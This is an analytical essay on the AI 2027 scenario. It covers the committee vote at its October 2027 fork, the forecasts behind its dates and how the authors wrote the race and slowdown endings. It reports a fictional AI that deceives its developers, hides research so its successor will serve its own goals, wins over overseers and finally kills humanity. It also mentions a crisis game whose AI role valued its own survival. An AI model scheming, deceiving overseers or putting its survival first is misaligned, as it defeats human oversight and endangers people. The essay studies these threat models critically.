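# Political Turning Points Chosen by the Authors of AI 2027 and Similar Scenarios

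## What happens at the fork in AI 2027?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about the arrival of artificial intelligence that outperforms people at every mental task. It starts in mid-2025 and ends around 2030. The story splits in two in October 2027, when a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using an AI whose own developers suspect it of working against them. If the committee carries on, AIs kill almost everyone by mid-2030. If it slows down, humans keep control of the technology, but only a very small number of people hold that control.

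The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published AI 2027 in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who had written a similar but rougher scenario in 2021. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the group's material in a livelier style. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read AI 2027.

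*AI 2027* is a scenario narrative, a detailed chronological story of one possible future. A forecaster can simply give a 30% chance that some government restricts AI by some date, but the writer of a scenario narrative has to choose which government acts, what it does and in which month, even when they have little idea. The point where such a story splits into two or more continuations is called its branch point, or fork. In *AI 2027*, the fork is the committee's vote. The committee keeps using the suspect AI in the race ending and votes to slow down in the slowdown ending.

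An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Developers train a modern AI rather than writing its goals line by line, so they have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned, and they can be wrong.

Nearly every political event around the fork in AI 2027 is exogenous, meaning that a writer added it instead of deriving it from a model. Quantitative models did inform the dates and speed of the technical progress around the fork. For example, a model of how quickly AI research speeds up as AIs take over more of the work can produce a date for some level of capability, but a writer has to decide whether a whistleblower comes forward in October.

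### The story up to October 2027

The leading AI company in the story is OpenBrain, an American firm that Kokotajlo and his co-authors invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its strategy is to build AIs that are good at AI research and use them to build better AIs. AI 2027 tracks this with an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 with Agent-1, and rises to 3 in January 2027 with Agent-2. By June, with Agent-3, it is 10, and most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute anything useful. In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed and makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

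The pressure against pausing comes from China. In mid-2026 its government strongly backs a national effort under a fictional company called DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. The American president responds with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both sides move military forces around Taiwan. By August DeepCent is two months behind. At Agent-4's pace, two months of work equal about eight years of normal algorithmic progress, so a lead that would matter little in an ordinary industry looks very valuable, and any pause seems to put it at risk.

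Most of the alternatives that come up in October are ones the administration has already considered and set aside. In February, nationalising OpenBrain comes up in a cabinet discussion, but the president drops the idea after his advisers, who are tech industry leaders, argue against it. In July, the trailing American companies ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the firm already has too much support from the president. In August, officials draft plans to seize rival companies' datacenters for OpenBrain and ask the Pentagon to prepare strikes on Chinese ones. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, but China's overtures lead to no agreement.

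AI 2027 tells the reader that Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check its honesty only on a narrow range of questions. As a result, it cares about succeeding and advancing AI research, and treats the rest of its instructions as a nuisance. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's.

The characters in the story have much less evidence. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, which is odd because noise should make an honest model perform worse. Tools that read the network's internal signals also suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Either finding could be a quirk, and the tools sometimes give false alarms. Together, the findings worry OpenBrain's alignment researchers enough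 that they circulate an internal memo. In tense meetings, the safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4, bring back Agent-3, and have it design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. They have not decided by the end of September.

Readers know that Agent-4 is plotting, so a vote to keep using it will seem close to suicidal to them. But the characters have only the memo, and they face the harder question of how much a company should give up because of some suspicious test results.

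### From the memo to the committee

In October 2027 a whistleblower passes the memo to the *New York Times*, which publishes a story headlined "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". Until then, the public had not heard of Agent-4. The story covers misalignment and also cites evaluations which found that Agent-4 has extreme capabilities in bioweapons and persuasion and could automate most white-collar jobs.

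A backlash follows quickly, with some help from Chinese and Russian propaganda bots. People were already suspicious, and OpenBrain's net approval was minus 35% in July. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a note that AI now does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024. Unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year, so the public is much angrier than the economic damage alone would suggest. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem, which in the slowdown ending puts it at the top of Gallup's poll for the first time.

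The tech industry and the intelligence agencies reply that America is in an arms race and has to be first. Congress rejects this argument and subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, declare that stopping AI is their top priority. Some worry about jobs, and others about misalignment or dangerous capabilities.

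America's allies discover that the United States had shown them only obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

The decision stays with the White House and OpenBrain. White House officials were nervous even before the leak, because AI progress had repeatedly surprised them over the previous year. They now worry about misalignment, about one private company holding so much power, and about jobs. They amend OpenBrain's existing government contract to create an Oversight Committee, a joint management body on which several government employees sit beside the company's leaders. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off when employees protest. It then announces that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government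 has now supplied the missing oversight.

A contract amendment can set up a committee quickly, without a vote in Congress. It also puts the company's own leaders on the committee that judges the company's most valuable product.

The committee hears both sides. The worried researchers want OpenBrain to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the entire project depends on an AI that may be misaligned. If the company keeps trusting it, they say, there is a serious chance that AIs will take over.

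Less worried researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that a slowdown would give up America's lead over DeepCent unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They consider both extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets some extra safety training and closer monitoring while the company proceeds at almost full speed.

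The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that the test results look bad but prove nothing. They disagree about who should carry the burden of proof while the results remain ambiguous. The chief executive's plan implicitly puts that burden on Agent-4's critics, since it keeps the AI in use until somebody finds something worse. The argument from China is also weaker than it sounds. Some call a treaty unlikely in the same month that China joins public calls for a pause, and only a couple of months after American diplomats failed to follow up on Chinese overtures, so a committee member could fairly have asked whether anyone had tried to negotiate one.

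### The two votes

On the website, *AI 2027* stops here and lets the reader choose an ending. The PDF edition prints the race ending first and the slowdown ending after it. The wording of the votes is the same in both editions.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 6–4 to continue internal use of Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| Reason the authors attach to the vote | None | Immense public pressure, and the members' own fears of misalignment |
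| What OpenBrain does first | Edits the document that sets out the AI's rules and retrains Agent-4 a little | Cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share and brings in several dozen outside researchers |
| Where this leads | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 | OpenBrain finds proof of deception and shuts Agent-4 down |

If two of the six members who vote to continue had switched sides, the ten-member committee would have voted to slow down. If only one had switched, the vote would have tied, and AI 2027 gives no rule for breaking a tie. It also doesn't name the members or specify which come from the company and which from the government, so readers can't tell which two people could have changed the outcome.

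Public pressure and fear do little to explain why the committee slows down in one ending but not in the other. The leak and the backlash happen before the story splits, so public pressure is just as immense in the race ending, and the same researchers have given the committee the same grounds for fear. Something else has to explain the different decisions, but AI 2027 includes no detail that would, such as two members reading the polls more closely.

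*AI 2027* gives the result of the race vote without explaining it. Readers can infer a motive from the arguments about China, or from what comes next, when OpenBrain's leaders too easily persuade themselves that a few quick fixes have dealt with the risk. The closest thing to an explanation comes a little later, in a remark in the November chapter that the committee had already decided things were probably fine. That position is at least coherent, and the chief executive's compromise had invited the members to take it. The quick fixes look very much like that compromise put into practice.

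The slowdown vote is milder than its name suggests, because it does not immediately end all internal use of Agent-4, as the worried researchers had requested. The faction that wants to go faster is still strong, and half a million copies of Agent-4 keep working, though they now have to write to each other in plain English. The main change is that people keep investigating. The outside researchers increase the company's alignment expertise fivefold. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research, catch them telling contradictory stories, and work out that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries it meant to use to make its successor serve its own goals. AI 2027 says in a note that this is enough evidence for OpenBrain's leadership and would be "far more than enough evidence for most people."

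In the race ending, the fixes make the warning signs disappear, and nobody with authority looks for more. The misalignment exists in both endings, and the vote determines whether anyone is still looking for it in time to address it.

### The race ending

Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4, and OpenBrain starts using the new model in November 2027. Agent-5 is superb at corporate politics and soon wins over the Oversight Committee. In the same month China's leader, who fears both American power and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public favours talks, but OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping while the US is winning, and the president agrees. *AI 2027* puts the last plausible chance of human control at around December. In 2028 Agent-5 spreads through the economy and the armed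 forces, and both countries set up special economic zones where AIs direct the building of millions of robots. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs broker a peace and together design Consensus-1, a system that replaces them both. It supposedly serves all humanity but actually serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it. For a while people live in luxury, with cures for most diseases and a generous basic income. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills the remaining humans with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories.

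In this ending, the president refuses the Chinese offer a few weeks after the committee's vote, a human decision that matters about as much as the vote itself. By then he has public support and an offer of better terms than anyone had in October. He also has advisers who depend on Agent-5. Readers aren't asked to choose an ending there, but the refusal is probably a political turning point too.

### The slowdown ending

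After shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain builds Safer-1, a model that reasons in readable English. It speeds up AI research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and DeepCent begins to close the gap. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry, to close the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. DeepCent's AIs still catch up in December, when OpenBrain has five times as much computing power. Researchers use Safer-1 to find a training method that works, and by January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned. Superintelligence follows in April with Safer-4. The Chinese model is misaligned, and in July it secretly offers to betray its own government in exchange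 for a share of the resources of space. A treaty results, again enforced by a jointly designed Consensus-1. The vice president wins the election in November 2028. Poverty and many diseases disappear, a bloodless coup planned by AI brings elections to China around 2030, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

The president is still not cautious after the October slowdown. In February 2028, Safer-3 lays out three strategies for him, including a compromise with China that would leave more time to handle the dangers. After consulting the Oversight Committee, he chooses to race for victory instead. The peace in July owes more to a bargain between two AIs than to the diplomats' work. The same is true of the peace in the race ending, but in the slowdown ending one of the two AIs is on the side of the people it works for.

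The ending leaves a troubling question about who controls the AIs. When OpenBrain absorbs its rivals, the Oversight Committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The committee has the final say over the AIs' rules, and the AIs rank its formal orders above those of any individual leader. Some members fantasise about taking over the world, but they are held back for now because every member can read the records of what the others ask the AIs to do. During the 2028 campaign, the committee agrees to give both parties equal access to Safer-3. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this partly to idealism and partly to fear that someone would tell the press. When the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AIs, the vice president answers that Congress would be too slow, and most voters do not pursue the issue.

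An appendix to AI 2027 considers what happens next. It assumes that a committee cannot hold all the hard power and leave elections alone forever, because people will eventually notice and ask for the power back. The members might then give it up. A few who believe in democracy could alert the press or Congress, and a divided committee could not turn all the AIs against its critics. Control might widen to Congress first and then to the public. The members might instead keep power, because some are ambitious and others have old misdeeds that a superintelligent investigator would uncover. Their AI could offer them a nearly risk-free route to permanent rule that need not look undemocratic. AI 2027 calls both outcomes plausible. It also suggests that the real struggle would probably have taken place out of sight in 2028, and that by 2030 every committee member would know the result, whether or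 not anyone else did.

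## Which parts of the story were calculated and which were chosen?

AI 2027 names the month in which an AI overtakes the best human researchers and the month in which a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, but only the first date is supported by a forecast. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander credits the project's research supplements with turning the scenario from "cool story to research-backed debate contribution". He lists supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. His description fits the technical half of the story well enough, but none of the supplements he lists is about legislatures, public opinion or diplomacy, so the political half lacks similar support.

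### What the forecasts take in and put out

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human engineer using 5% of its computing power.

Their simpler method extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this length by the time a skilled person would need. In early 2025 the best public model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that this length doubles roughly every 4.5 months, perhaps faster as time goes on, and estimate when it will reach the level needed for a superhuman coder. Lifland's central guess for that level is ten years of human work,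 and Jurkovic's is six weeks.

The second method starts from the predicted date when AIs will max out RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It then adds time for difficulties the test leaves out. For example, Lifland adds three months for handling very large codebases and six for working without anyone to check the results. These figures assume the 2024 rate of progress, and the simulation shortens the delays as AI speeds up research.

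In April 2025, Lifland's median date was 2027 by the first method and 2028 by the second. Jurkovic's was 2027 by both. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch got 2032 by the second method. The story uses March 2027, which is fairly early, although every forecaster considered 2027 one of the most likely single years.

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) starts from the factories that make AI chips. He expects chips to become about 1.35 times as efficient each year while production grows 1.65-fold. Together, these would raise the world's stock of AI computing power tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. He gives the two or three largest users 15–20% each by the end of that period, up from 5–10%. Within the share held by the leading company, OpenBrain, research experiments take 4% in 2024 and 35% in late 2027. A small part runs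 the AI researchers, and its size determines how many copies OpenBrain can have and how fast they think.

Dean calls his forecasts of chip production and ownership "uncertain but informed", and his breakdown of what the company does with its chips "a best guess not an informed forecast". He also warns that the later parts of the forecast depend heavily on the rapid progress that happens in AI 2027. The story therefore supplies some of the forecast's inputs as well as using its results.

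### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) likewise take the superhuman coder's arrival date, March 2027, from the story and estimate how quickly AI would improve after that. They divide the route to superintelligence into three gaps and estimate how long human researchers would need to cross each one without AI help and with a fixed supply of chips. They then estimate how much the AIs at each end of a gap would speed up research, and run a simulation in which the speed-up grows from the first value to the second.

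| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast (80% interval) | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) | AI R&D progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 4 years, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, as good as the best human one but faster and cheaper | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years | 25 |
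| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human one | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence, vastly better than the best human at every mental task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | n/a | 2,000 |

The first gap, between a superhuman coder and an AI as good as the best researchers, shows how the method works. Kokotajlo and Lifland see a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be that good, in which case the gap is zero. Otherwise, it might lack some skills that new training could supply, or there might be a deeper scientific obstacle. They estimate that either problem would take two to five years of human work to solve, and their combined median for the gap is four years. Four years of work would take almost ten months at a constant multiplier of 5, and about two months at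 25. In the simulation, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, and the median is about 0.3 years, or a little under four months.

AI 2027 gets the 19 years for the second gap by assuming diminishing returns, with each doubling of all the research ever done improving the AIs by the same proportion. It counts about 10 years of research, at the 2025 rate, up to an AI that matches the company's median researcher, and 5 more up to one that matches its best, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next milestone is defined as twice as big a jump, so the total has to grow by 1.5 twice over, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19. The 5 years is a guess, and if it were 10, the same formula would give 60 years for the second gap, more than three times as long.

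The multipliers involve even more judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods to arrive at 25 for the superhuman researcher. Multiplying the effects of all the separate ways such AIs might help gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. The other two methods gave 26 and 24, and relied on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, a survey of eight friends who were or had been at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and an earlier survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland disclose all of this, and in December 2025 they added a note saying the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

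"Calculated" here means only that readers can trace how 19 years of human research turns into a few months, change any input they disagree with, and see how the date moves. They can't do this with the leak to the *New York Times*.

### Where politics enters the models

At the start of their forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic assume "no government or self-imposed slowdown", along with no pandemic, solar flare, nuclear war or major disruption to supply chains. Their model therefore excludes laws that limit training and decisions by companies to wait.

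Lifland and Jurkovic also give an "all-things-considered" forecast, which uses judgement to adjust the results for outside influences such as geopolitics and the economy. It moves Lifland's median to 2030 and Jurkovic's to 2028. Some of the delay may reflect regulation or a public backlash, but they do not break it down by cause. The story does not use the later dates.

The takeoff forecast has no political inputs. Its variables are research time, the multipliers and diminishing returns, and nothing in the simulation can make a company stop between one milestone and the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold training compute fixed because they ran out of time to model its growth, not to represent a government cap.

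Dean's forecast includes some politics as fixed background. He assumes that the United States enforces its chip export controls poorly, that smuggling into China continues and that China puts nearly all its computing power into a single national project. These are predictions about governments, and he fixes each one without estimating how likely it is. He treats company policy the same way. He assumes the leading company devotes about 3% of its internal research computing to alignment throughout 2027, though a worried board or a new law could quickly change that figure.

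The forecasts also cover only the race ending. Dean labels his figures for the last quarter of 2027 "racing", and Kokotajlo and Lifland list the story's milestone dates for the race ending. Neither supplement has a matching column for the slowdown ending. After October, then, the race ending follows a modelled path, but the numbers in the slowdown ending are invented.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the separate timelines and takeoff forecasts with a single model, which still left out politics. In a later update, the AI Futures Project clarified that the model's dates are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". They estimate how soon advanced AI could arrive if nobody with the power to slow it down does so. A reader who wants to predict the actual date would also need to judge what governments and companies will do.

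### Model output, extrapolation and choice

The dates of the four milestones and the main multipliers were calculated with models, though they differ somewhat from the forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting their forecasts after fixing the story's dates, so superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending but in April 2028 in their median forecast. The number of AI copies OpenBrain can run was also calculated with a model.

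Most of the technical detail in AI 2027 for 2025 and 2026 is extrapolated from trends. The AI Futures Project says it extended straight lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores, and calls this part of the scenario "substantially more grounded than what follows". Examples include the growing size of OpenBrain's training runs and China's roughly constant 12% share of the world's AI computing power. In 2027, progress begins to depart from these straight lines because AI is speeding up AI research.

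The authors chose all the political turning points. Tabletop exercises and expert feedback informed these choices, but no formula produced them. In most cases, the authors also mention an alternative that the characters could have taken.

| Month | What the authors chose | An alternative within the story |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | The president declines to nationalise OpenBrain | A staff memo sets out options up to full nationalisation |
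| July 2027 | Rival companies' push for regulation fails | The president backs rules that slow OpenBrain |
| August 2027 | China's treaty overtures lead nowhere | American diplomats are already sketching an arms control treaty |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the memo | Nobody leaks, since OpenBrain has been firing safety sympathisers for fear of exactly this |
| October 2027 | The committee votes 6–4 | The authors wrote both results |
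| November 2027, slowdown ending | The president merges American computing power under OpenBrain | Rivals sue, or demand enormous payments |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | The United States and China fail to agree a treaty | A pause, a joint research project or an international regulator |

The merger combines a calculated number with a chosen event. Dean's forecast gives the leading company about 20% of the world's AI computing power, and the merger raises this to 50%. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues reasonably explain the ceiling by saying that the United States has about 70%, but 20 points of that are too scattered, too hard to secure or too busy with critical work to move. The merger itself happens because the rivals' leaders cooperate. They file no lawsuits and accept token payments, and in return they and much of their staff join OpenBrain. An executive who held out for a court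 hearing could have delayed the merger until it no longer mattered, and no forecast estimates how likely that is.

In December the plot is even more clearly a choice. Diplomats consider doing nothing, going to war, halting AI development, merging the two countries' research and creating an international regulator. Both governments have already been working on ways to check compliance, and the AIs are confident that a strict scheme could work if each side let the other help design and inspect the equipment. The AI Futures Project says that the main obstacle is political, because neither country wants to be seen giving in. The talks produce no agreement. A treaty would also have been believable, and it would have led to a very different 2028.

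Before October, the president's choices all keep OpenBrain moving at full speed, as the timelines forecast assumes. The president leaves the company in private hands, ignores its rivals and doesn't pursue the Chinese overtures. If the president had accepted the rivals' regulations in July, the superhuman researcher would probably not have arrived in August and the model's later dates would no longer have applied. Kokotajlo and colleagues may well have chosen inaction because they thought it was the most likely response, not because it was convenient. But the model's dates can't be evidence that governments will stay passive, because they were calculated on that assumption.

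### How much does the vote change the speed of research?

The multiplier lets us compare the committee's decision with the authors' uncertainty about the technology. One month brings about 5.8 years of progress at the human pace with Agent-4's multiplier of 70, and about 1.7 years with Safer-1's multiplier of 20. The vote therefore changes the speed of progress by a factor of 3.5.

During 2027, the AIs in the story go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this pace roughly their median guess, but think progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. A year's progress might then take five years or ten weeks. The vote that decides whether humanity survives changes the pace of research by less than this uncertainty in either direction.

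The takeoff forecast has an even wider interval. The median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is 13 months, and the 80% interval runs from three months to more than 70 years. That interval leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among the things they had no time to model.

The two endings would be hard to tell apart from the pace of research alone. A committee that slowed down during a fast takeoff could produce the same progress as one that raced during a takeoff a few times slower than forecast.

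The factor of 3.5 applies only at the moment of the switch. In the race ending the multiplier keeps rising, to around 250 in November and 2,000 in December on the takeoff forecast's figures, so the gap grows much larger before the slowdown ending catches up. In the slowdown ending, Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200 by February 2028, and superintelligence arrives in April, four months later than in the race ending. April 2028 is also the median date in the takeoff forecast, which contains no slowdown. The vote to slow down therefore delays superintelligence by about as long as the gap between the race ending and the forecast's median.

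Safer-1's multiplier of 20 is also closer to a plot choice than a calculated result. None of the three forecasts estimates how much speed a company would lose by making its AI reason in readable English. AI 2027 chose 20, which is low enough to set OpenBrain back and high enough to keep it in the race. If the multiplier were 5, DeepCent would pull well ahead before the merger could help, and the slowdown ending might not have a happy version. DeepCent's multiplier of 150 in February 2028 and the 40% by which American cyberattacks slow China's progress are also closer to plot choices, although readers could easily mistake them for model output.

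The timelines, takeoff and compute forecasts have no variable for whether people catch Agent-4's deception in time. They can describe how fast OpenBrain progresses in each ending, but the authors wrote the events that determine whether people survive.

### What the corrections change

Much of the published criticism of the models concerned the possibility that each doubling in the length of tasks AIs can do takes less time than the one before. Lifland originally gave this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%, and in those cases each doubling took 10% less time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1), so AIs could handle tasks of any length by the end of 2028, almost regardless of the length they could handle at the start.

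The assumption that doublings accelerate also hides disagreements, and it partly builds in an early date. Lifland's central guess is that a superhuman coder must handle tasks that take ten years, while Jurkovic's is six weeks, about 80 times shorter. If the task length AI can handle doubled at a steady rate, covering that gap would take about 29 months. With accelerating doublings it would take about eight, even before AI begins to speed up research.

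Lifland revised the models in May 2025, and credits Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of the changes. He lowered the starting chance of accelerating growth and made it rise as tasks get longer. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 by the trend method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 by the method that starts from RE-Bench. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns, alone added 13 months to one median and 8 to the other. Notes added to the forecast in December disclosed a coding error that had exaggerated the early speed-ups from AI and shifted the median by about nine months. The project also replaced a graph on the main website because the original curve had not come from the model.

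The new model that month predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because its creators expected less help from AI before that point. In its later update, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. That is fairly accurate for such a specific story, and more accurate than the revisions alone would suggest.

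These corrections don't make the committee's vote more or less plausible in itself, because the vote rests on a guess about how officials behave under pressure, which the code could not test. But the dates affect the politics because they determine who is in office. In the story, the vote comes seven months after the superhuman coder. With the same gap, Lifland's revised medians would put the vote in September 2029 or October 2030. By then the president who set up the Oversight Committee would have left the White House, and the election in which his vice president campaigns on AI would be over. Lifland still considered 2027 a serious possibility after the revision, so the vote could still happen under the original officials. But on his central estimates, different people would be on the committee, and they would vote after roughly two or three more years of laws, elections and AI incidents.

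## How did the authors settle on these two endings?

The authors wrote the race ending first, starting in the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. After finishing it, they went back to October 2027 in the scenario and wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control.

### The order of writing

In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland recalls writing most of a first draft of the story in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and the three worked on nearly every part of the story for another nine months.

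Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. In the foreword to the PDF edition, they say they did this "many times", until they had a finished story they found plausible. They also say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending.

Starting over helps because a writer who has already reached 2030 knows which events of 2026 mattered and can check that they make sense. But the authors used their own sense of plausibility to decide when to stop. Without the discarded drafts, nobody else can count how many ended in disaster or how many included anything like the committee's vote.

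After finishing the race ending, the authors wrote a second branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. That branch also went through several versions.

These two ways of writing can lead to opposite political decisions, even when the writer's beliefs are the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a writer gives the committee a 20% chance of slowing down, and thinks humans keep control half the time if it slows down and 5% of the time if it races. If the writer asks what happens next, the committee races, because that is four times as likely. If the writer asks how humans might keep control, the committee slows down. There is a 10% chance that it slows down and humans keep control, and a 4% chance that it races and they keep control, so about 71% of the futures in which humans keep control include a vote to slow down.

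The order of writing also limited where the story could fork. The slowdown ending had to branch off from the race story, and by October 2027 in that story, Agent-4 was already misaligned and OpenBrain already had a great deal of power. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that the slowdown ending inherits both problems. If they had started in 2025 and asked how humans could keep control, they might well have chosen an earlier turning point, such as the rival companies' request for regulation in July 2027. They explored many other branches while writing, and they invite readers to start their own wherever they think the story first goes wrong.

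At the start of AI 2027, the authors say that their "goal is predictive accuracy" and that the story is not a recommendation. They repeat this warning for the slowdown ending in a box just before the choice of endings. They do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, although they do think slowing down is better than racing. Within the slowdown ending, they call its alignment assumptions optimistic and attribute the good outcome partly to luck and to virtuous people winning power struggles.

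These statements are consistent, but "predictive accuracy" has to mean something different in each ending. The race ending forecasts what will happen, while the slowdown ending forecasts how things would go well if they did. The slowdown ending could be very accurate in that sense even if success were very unlikely, so it gives readers no reason to expect a government to slow down. Because the website offers the two endings side by side, readers can easily mistake them for two answers to the same question.

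### How likely is each step meant to be?

In August 2026, Kokotajlo told the podcast of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that AI 2027 was "our best guess at each moment" of what would most likely happen next. Lifland's account on AXRP is more complicated, because he thinks that writing down the most likely event at every step would make the story too quiet. A dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month probably won't happen in any given month, so a story built from monthly best guesses would never include it. But over the 30 months between the publication of AI 2027 and the committee's vote, the event has about a 60% chance of happening at least once.

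The authors tried to allow for this by including some surprising events. Lifland thinks they probably should have included more, although each one would have been easy for critics to attack.

Many political shocks, such as a leak or a sudden resignation, are unlikely in any particular month but quite likely over several years. AI 2027 could therefore sensibly include a whistleblower in October 2027 even if nobody on the team expected a leak that month. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the committee's decision, because the committee votes once and the authors had to pick a result.

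The team tried to write what it thought most likely on the most important broad questions, which Lifland says include misalignment and how involved the government becomes. It then filled in details it knew were individually improbable. For example, Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals the story's AIs end up with. By this standard, the government's growing role at OpenBrain is a forecast and the size of the committee is a detail. The 6–4 vote is harder to classify, because the split looks like a detail but everything that happens to humanity afterwards depends on it.

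### The hopeful ending they could not make realistic

Lifland says the authors wrote a second ending partly to assume success and see which decisions would have had to go differently. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more confident of disaster than they were, and thought that two would appeal to more readers. The last two reasons are about how readers would receive the story and are unrelated to what a real committee would do.

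The authors first tried to write a good ending in which humanity would survive even if two or three months were too short to solve alignment. In that version, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop after they find blatant misalignment. The two countries then sign a treaty that limits computing power, with humans rather than AIs leading the negotiations. Researchers take one to twenty years or more to solve alignment, and a large part of humanity gets some say in what the eventual superintelligence is for. The authors gave up on this version because they couldn't make the geopolitics feel realistic.

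The ending they published is easier to believe but much less safe. Lifland agrees that humanity gets luckier than it should in this ending. OpenBrain has only a few months to spare, and its new training method happens to work, though its researchers can't be very confident that it has.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested to Lifland that the slowdown ending mostly forecasts what governments would do and is to some degree "wishcasting", or presenting a hope as a prediction, about alignment. Lifland called this a good way to put it. But it seems a little generous to the political forecast, because the authors needed humans to keep control and chose the vote to slow down with that in mind, which makes the vote partly wishful too. The description fits the later events better. The president still wants to win the race and the December treaty talks still fail, though an author who was simply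 being hopeful could have written both differently.

The authors spent months on the problem and couldn't find a convincing route to a treaty, which is some evidence that a treaty would be difficult. It is weaker evidence that no treaty will happen. One reader of AI 2027 replied that big political changes tend to sound unrealistic in advance, and gave the example of a Soviet leader who lets the republics leave. A forecaster who had predicted that would also have struggled to write a convincing month-by-month account of it. The authors have since returned to the problem in *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo describes as a recommendation, not a prediction.

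### The tabletop exercises

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act as governments, companies and AIs in an unfolding crisis. They used feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of AI governance experts and dozens of technical experts.

Reviewers like these are good at catching mistakes, such as a legal power that the president doesn't have, but they are less useful for determining how a committee would vote. They were reacting to a draft in which the authors had already made most of the choices, and a reviewer can find an event plausible without expecting it to happen. The authors would have learned more by stopping each reviewer just before the vote and asking how likely each result was. They don't appear to have published anything like that.

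In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing a crisis simulation with about a dozen people, each in the role of someone with influence over AI. One played the American president, another played the president's chief of staff, and a third represented the entire AI safety community. The players drew on their experience in areas such as AI and national security, and a member of the AI 2027 team ran the game. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which AI improved at the pace forecast in AI 2027. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

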